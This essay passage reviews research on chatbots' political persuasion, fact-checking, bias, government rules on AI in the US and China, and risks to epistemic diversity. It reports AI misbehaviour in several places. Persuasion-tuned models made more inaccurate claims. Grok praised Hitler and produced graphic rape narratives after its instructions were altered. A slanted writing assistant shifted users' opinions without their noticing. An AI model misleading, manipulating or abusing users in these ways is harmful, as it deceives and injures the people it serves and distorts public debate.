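Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on AI and political persuasion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect. The shift in conspiracy beliefs faded much less, perhaps because people often hear new arguments about tax or immigration but rarely about the moon landing.

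The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Training open models to choose the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
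| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

To make the chatbot more persuasive, the researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%, and instructing the chatbot to use facts raised it by 27%. Personalization, which many people fear most, had little effect.

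The successful changes all led models to make more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Accuracy tended to fall at the same time. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, but when the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and almost 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

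The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also had no added persuasive effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a short conversation will probably include some weak ones, and the reader has no quick way to tell which they are.

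These experiments show that chatbots can persuade, but Williams's premise is that they persuade people better than human experts do. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with people in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Their chatbot, based on Claude, argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. It was no more persuasive than a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, either immediately or five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three issues, a chatbot was no more persuasive than short campaign advertisements. A video can't answer a viewer's doubts as a live expert could, so if anything this comparison should have favoured the chatbot.

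### Chatbots against web search

Many people who ask a chatbot about politics would otherwise have used a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others searched the web. Everyone rated their agreement with a set of true and false statements before and after doing the research.

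Doing research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones by almost the same amount among chatbot users and search engine users. The chatbot users finished 6–10% faster. Both groups also moved toward progressive views on the topics they had researched by similar amounts, so the shift among chatbot users may not be due to a left-wing slant in the models.

In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a particular view or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction measurably changed what people learned. This is surprising given Hackenburg and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that these participants had their own questions to answer and so steered the conversation themselves.

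*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a newer model, GPT-5 mini, and topics such as school uniforms and vegetarianism. About two-thirds of participants kept their opinion unchanged whichever tool they used, and the two groups picked up similar numbers of new arguments. Most of the 194 participants were in Sub-Saharan Africa, and a sample that small could easily have missed a modest difference. The paper also cites a much larger set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, in which people who learned from LLMs gained shallower knowledge than people who used web search.

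On this evidence, a person who switches from Google to ChatGPT ends up about as well informed as before. Any large gain would have to come from people who would otherwise have relied on a social media feed or looked nothing up at all. Neither trial included a group like that, and participants in both were told to do research, which many people never do.

Chatbots are also becoming harder to compare with search engines. Luettgau and colleagues compared a search engine that had no AI features with chatbots that mostly couldn't search the web. Search engines now show AI summaries, and *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which those summaries also shifted opinions.

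### Fact-checks on request

On X, users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 such requests in English, made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. People were asking about claims as they came across them, not as part of an experiment.

On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity did 57.7% of the time, not far below the 64% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. When both chatbots judged the same post, one called it true and the other false in 13.6% of cases. The versions of Grok that software developers use agreed more closely with the human fact-checkers than the version on X did.

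In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that the chatbots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier research. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. Republicans and Democrats also responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity.

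Some of these requests may be replacing human corrections. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes research by Zhou and Hou on Community Notes, X's system for letting users write corrections to posts. In the three months after Grok's launch on X, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than expected from the earlier trend. For Williams's comparison, this means chatbots are partly displacing another source of corrections as well as misleading posts.

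An older experiment had a much worse result. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. They measured discernment, the gap between people's belief in true headlines and in false ones. Human fact-checks widened the gap by 18 percentage points. Fact-checks by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, didn't widen it.

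ChatGPT correctly labeled 90% of the false headlines as false. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled only three as true and four as false, and gave uncertain answers about the rest. Belief in the true headlines it labeled false fell by about 13 points, and belief in the false headlines it gave uncertain answers about rose by about 9 points.

The two studies probably got different results largely because they used different models. GPT-3.5 had to judge news from its training text, whereas newer chatbots can look it up. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. They made one version lean left and another lean right by changing the chatbot's instructions and the news sites it could use. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot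 and the user had opposing politics. But incorrect and inconclusive verdicts also changed people's trust, so although better models have made verdicts more reliable, they haven't made users much better at noticing the bad ones.

### Warning people about bias

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) is one of the most direct tests of whether chatbots pull people toward expert consensus. The researchers first surveyed Americans on six questions, such as whether rent control works or whether tax cuts pay for themselves, and found that 93% disagreed with most academic economists on at least one. The 2,144 participants, all drawn from this group, each discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

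Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. The strongest warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw the strongest one. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34% with no warning and 22% with the strongest one.

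The transcripts showed little sign that warned participants stopped paying attention or dismissed what ChatGPT told them, as DiGiuseppe and Robison had thought they might. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, so a warning could reduce future use as well as the effect of one conversation. The warning worked on both Democrats and Republicans.

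Still, an explicit attack on the chatbot's neutrality left nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect intact. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general caution before the conversation, with no mention of party, also made people harder to persuade. Such a caution helps protect people from a manipulative chatbot, but it might equally stop a truthful one from correcting their misconceptions. Politicians who accuse chatbots of bias repeat their warnings far more often than any experiment does.

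### From one conversation to a population

All these experiments measure the effect on people who talk to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues stress that persuasion also requires getting people to talk to one. They advertised on Meta's platforms, offering a dollar for a conversation with their chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In their 2024 study, Costello and colleagues likewise thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot.

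The average fall in belief among all believers is the share who ask a chatbot multiplied by the average fall among those who ask. The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the larger of the two effects from the 2024 study, a fall of 16.8 points, and the additional 25% of participants whose belief dropped below the midpoint because of the conversation. The calculation is based on the assumptions that each person who asks has one conversation and that the chatbot argues against the theory as effectively as GPT-4 Turbo did when instructed to.

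| Share of believers who ask | Average fall among all believers (points) | Believers taken below the midpoint, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 25,000 |
| 50% | 8.4 | 125,000 |

If one believer in ten asks a chatbot about the theory, the average effect across all believers falls from almost 17 points to less than 2, which would be hard to detect in an ordinary opinion poll. Still, in a country with 20 million believers, half a million of them would no longer think the theory more likely true than false. If half of those who asked would have found the same facts through a search engine, the chatbot's own contribution would be half of each figure in the table. But people who use chatbots daily might have many such conversations, and the effects could add up.

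Chatbots can also reach people who never ask them a question, since everyone who reads a thread on X can see Grok's reply. But these readers don't converse with the chatbot, and neither do people who see AI summaries in search results. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

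## Who controls the pull, and would it be good for democracy?

Chatbots can be about as persuasive arguing for a false claim as arguing against it, so their effect on public opinion depends on who shapes their answers. AI companies shape them the most, but governments and company owners have tried to change them for political reasons, with mixed success.

### The American dispute over "woke AI"

Many American conservatives think AI companies already favour the left. In a speech in Alabama on 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance called the creators of almost every powerful model extremely secular and extremely progressive, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk". He said that without accountability they would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat" (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). Zimmermann (2026)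 reports in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* that he called this a threat to free speech. Critics in Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots being weaponized* make a narrower complaint, that chatbots draw on left-leaning news outlets. Molloy (2026) replies in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* that Musk is the person who has been caught putting his politics into a chatbot.

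The conservative charge has some support, since most tests place the leading chatbots to the left of the average American voter. But companies may not have intended this. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a late 2025 analysis, calls the lean unsurprising because so much training text comes from Wikipedia and from Reddit, whose users lean left.

President Trump took up the complaint in July 2025, when he signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize scientific inquiry and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality"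 requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

These principles can conflict. The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Social scientists study both, and a truthful answer about hiring discrimination has to report their findings. A company would have to guess whether an official would consider that answer science or dogma.

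The order works through contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can charge it for the cost of removing its model. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to ask every vendor for basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the system prompt and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

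In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that this lets companies evaluate themselves, and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Her organization and other civil society groups had warned the budget office that buying Grok violated the administration's own order, citing Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust deniers' talking points. But the administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Defense Department platform that more than 3 million people can access. Officials could use a neutrality rule to favour the companies they like by enforcing it selectively.

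Agencies now apply the order in different ways. In May 2026 the Department of Energy set mandatory procedures in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for much of the government, softened its approach after Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies criticized a draft, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the October version dropped most of the neutrality wording and asked only for "reasonable efforts" to make models respond factually. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance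 on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance mandatory and supplies standard wording for contracts.

These rules all cover what the government buys, so they don't have to affect the chatbots the public uses. When Brookings tested five mainstream chatbots a few months after the order, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. Companies may still feel indirect pressure, since federal contracts are valuable and one model is cheaper to maintain than two.

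### Musk and Grok

In July 2025 a user on X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day he released a version that answered "sub-replacement fertility rates".

xAI made a broader change when it told Grok to stop avoiding politically incorrect claims and to treat subjective views in the media as biased. Within days, according to The Argument, Grok was praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and endorsing a second Holocaust. It also produced graphic rape narratives about particular users. xAI had to withdraw many of the changes.

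Grok moved to the right, though less than Musk wanted. The New York Times compared the May and July 2025 versions and found that answers to more than half of its questions had shifted right, particularly those about government and the economy. Brookings found a clear rightward shift on one political quiz, while another quiz classed Grok as an "establishment liberal". In a Washington Post test described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but more of its answers leaned left than right.

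The economics blogger Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, concludes that AI developers find it hard to make models share their politics. He notes that in Renault and colleagues' study of fact-checks on X, Grok corrected Republicans' posts more often than Democrats'. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* disagrees, because the models' politics in Burn-Murdoch's results match their owners' preferences, with Grok more conservative than its rivals. Both are partly right. Musk could change a single answer overnight, but a model's general outlook comes from an enormous body of text and is much harder to change. An owner who wants to influence one election or suppress news of one scandal may only need to change a few answers.

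Other conservatives have also launched chatbots. Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, scored at the far right on both of Brookings's quizzes, though it answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently. In the Post's test, however, Arya made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The two tests used different methods and took place months apart, so Arya may have changed, or its training may have affected its quiz answers more than its arguments. Truth Search, from Trump's platform Truth Social, runs on the AI search engine Perplexity. It cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but still scored left of centre.

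These products have not visibly split the audience along party lines, since ChatGPT remains far ahead of its rivals. The clearest sign of sorting is on X, where Republicans prefer to ask Grok for fact-checks and Democrats prefer Perplexity. A conservative chatbot that worked as well as ChatGPT might attract many more people than Arya has.

### China's rules

China's government controls chatbots far more directly. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have required chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve, including patriotism and harmony. The rules also ban content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. To check compliance under a 2024 technical standard, companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and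 their models must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of those they should not answer.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured the effect in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026). They asked four Chinese models and several American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. DeepSeek refused roughly a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused very few. The differences between Chinese and American models were larger than those between asking in Chinese and in English. This suggests that censorship of Chinese-language training text is not the only cause, although it is hard to separate companies' own choices from the state's demands.

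On other subjects, DeepSeek resembles its American rivals. In an experiment described in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper put the same 15 questions to DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Claude in several languages, and all three tended to express liberal, secular values. The Chinese state seems to have changed the answers it cares about most and left many others unchanged.

Williams's argument also works with the Party in place of the experts. He expects commercial pressure to reward accuracy, but companies need the state's approval to operate in China, so there it rewards obedience on these subjects. A chatbot's patience and wide knowledge would help it defend an official account of the Tiananmen massacre, just as they help it answer doubts about vaccines. The state also censors newspapers and social media, so a Chinese chatbot could be no worse than the sources it replaces without bringing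 anyone closer to what historians know.

The state's line does not spread quite as easily as experts' findings, though. A chatbot that refuses to answer doesn't persuade the user, who may suspect that there is something to hide. China also relies on tests before release, legal penalties and a censored internet. Musk had none of these, and his attempt to change Grok wholesale ended in public embarrassment.

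### Elite capture

Even without a censor, chatbots may serve the powerful. Elite capture means that a privileged group controls an institution or technology and uses it for its own ends. As applied to chatbots, the objection has three premises:

1. A few companies make the chatbots that most people use.
2. Those companies decide which sources and specialists count.
3. The "moderate" views that result suit people who already hold power.

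Hardly anyone disputes that control is concentrated, and the companies can also choose which authorities their chatbots rely on. The Argument reports that Wikipedia, the New York Times and scientific journals were among the largest sources in datasets used to train Google's T5 and Meta's Llama, and that post-training then teaches models to defer to mainstream experts. The choice of authorities matters most when specialists disagree. For example, an epidemiologist and an economist may give different advice about closing schools, and an answer that includes only one expert's advice favors that side even if everything in it is accurate.

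The claim about moderate views is more contentious. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* points out that "moderate" comes from the Latin for "controlled", and argues that praise of consensus and civility serves to keep political debate "within strict bounds". On this view, centrists like chatbots because chatbots marginalize critics of an economic order that failed in 2008. The etymology is weak evidence, but Matthews's account of network television offers a better argument.

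In the 1960s, American networks relied on official sources, which created the illusion that everyone important held similar views. Viewers learned to be suspicious of opinions outside that range. People remember the newsreader Walter Cronkite's turn against the Vietnam War partly because such moments were rare. CBS fired Howard K. Smith for siding with the Freedom Riders. He could say the same things on television a few years later, once the country's mood had changed, but by then it was too late to help them.

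Market pressure discourages only bias that people notice. Defenders of chatbots can argue that companies lose customers when their chatbots are visibly biased, and the MechaHitler episode, after which xAI had to retreat, supports this. But a voter in Japan had little chance of discovering that chatbots favoured the Communist Party, which came to light only because researchers tested for it. Grok also kept its place in the federal government despite its public failures.

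Smith also disputes the idea that social media is the democratic alternative. He cites research showing that hostile, status-seeking people are especially visible in online political discussion, and that casual users are leaving while committed partisans stay. He argues that someone who talks to an AI hears something closer to the country's average opinion than someone who talks to like-minded people on X. This is a strong argument against treating X as representative of the public. But chatbots aren't representative either, because the people who write the encyclopaedia entries, news articles and Reddit posts that chatbots are trained on are not a cross-section of the public, and companies alter the result again in post-training.

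### Epistemic autonomy

One objection is that relying on chatbots, even accurate ones, could weaken epistemic autonomy, which is a person's ability to form beliefs by their own reasoning and choice of sources. If a voter copied all her beliefs about tax policy from a chatbot, and all of them were true, she might still be unable to explain why, notice when they stopped being true, or judge how they related to her values. The objection assumes that people who can get a conclusion instantly will stop weighing the reasons for it. It also assumes that democracy needs citizens who weigh reasons, because experts can't settle questions of value for them.

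People check less when a summary is available. According to The Argument, Pew found that users ended their browsing session after 26% of searches with an AI summary and 16% of searches without one. A later study found that the share of searches ending without a click rose from 54% to 72% when summaries appeared. These figures are only weak evidence of lost autonomy, since some searches, such as for a museum's opening hours, don't need a second source.

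In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing assistant with a deliberate slant could shift its users' opinions. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to suggest text either for or against social media. Independent judges found that the assistant's slant affected what people wrote. In a survey afterwards, participants' own opinions had also shifted toward that slant, although most of them had not noticed it.

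The people in this experiment accepted the assistant's suggestions while doing something else. They hadn't asked for its opinion or read an argument that convinced them. The experiment covered only one topic, and it measured opinions right after the task, so the shift may not have lasted. But it used a much weaker model than current ones, and far more people use chatbots to help them write than to decide how to vote.

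The best reply is that people already defer to others. Few people who believe vaccines are safe have read a clinical trial; most trust a doctor, a newspaper or a relative. Choosing whom to trust is part of reasoning well. A chatbot may also make people reason more because, as Williams says, they can keep questioning it long after a person would lose patience. In the debunking experiments, conversations without counterevidence did not reduce conspiracy beliefs, so participants were responding to reasons as well as to the chatbot's authority.

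But deferring to one source about everything is riskier than deferring to several. A woman might trust her doctor about medicine, her union about wages and the local paper about the council, and those sources can contradict one another. If she asks ChatGPT about all three subjects instead, one company's decisions can affect every answer.

Users can also ask for the other side. The Argument acknowledges that a chatbot can produce the strongest case for or against almost any position, which newspapers rarely do on demand. However, people will ask only if they suspect they have heard just one side, and most participants in the writing experiment did not suspect this. In China, the chatbot may also refuse to present the other side.

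### Epistemic monoculture

In an epistemic monoculture, people rely on the same few sources, and so share the same errors and miss the same ideas. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, Williams himself accepts that chatbots may reduce the diversity of views. The danger depends on how similar the models are. Suppose two sources are each wrong about one claim in 20. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about only one claim in 400, so a reader who compares them will usually notice a problem. If they always make the same mistakes, comparing them won't reveal any of those mistakes.

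Different models produce very similar text. Jiang and colleagues (2025), whose work Smith quotes, call this the "Artificial Hivemind". When they repeatedly asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river and most of the rest to a weaver. Sourati and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from linguistics, psychology and computer science, and conclude that LLMs reinforce dominant styles and marginalize other voices and ways of reasoning. They expect the effect to grow as more people rely on the same models.

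Chatbots that produce similar metaphors may still give different verdicts on the news. In Renault and colleagues' data, Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. Chatbots that search the web find different pages and evaluate them differently, so they are less likely to give the same answers about breaking stories than about subjects they answer from their training text.

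Smith would welcome some homogenization. He thinks social media has pushed society too far toward anarchy, and that a country can't get much done if its citizens are always fighting. He is surely right about settled facts, since nobody benefits when half the public is wrong about vaccines. But he admits that getting everyone to believe the same thing is different from getting them to believe the correct thing.

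Smith's own career illustrates the drawback. He became known as a graduate student in 2011 by mocking eminent macroeconomists who dismissed fiscal stimulus, and he says he would have had "zero chance" of breaking in to the media of 1971. Those economists were the experts, and a chatbot trained to defer to them might have told readers that Smith was a crank.

Expert consensus changes when someone publishes a good objection and other specialists come to accept it. Chatbots can follow such changes because companies train new models on newer text. They follow them less reliably as people write more of that text with chatbots' help, and as companies train models on other models' output. The Decoder suggests that Grok may have learned from other chatbots' answers, which would help explain why a model that Musk promoted as an alternative to them still leans the same way.
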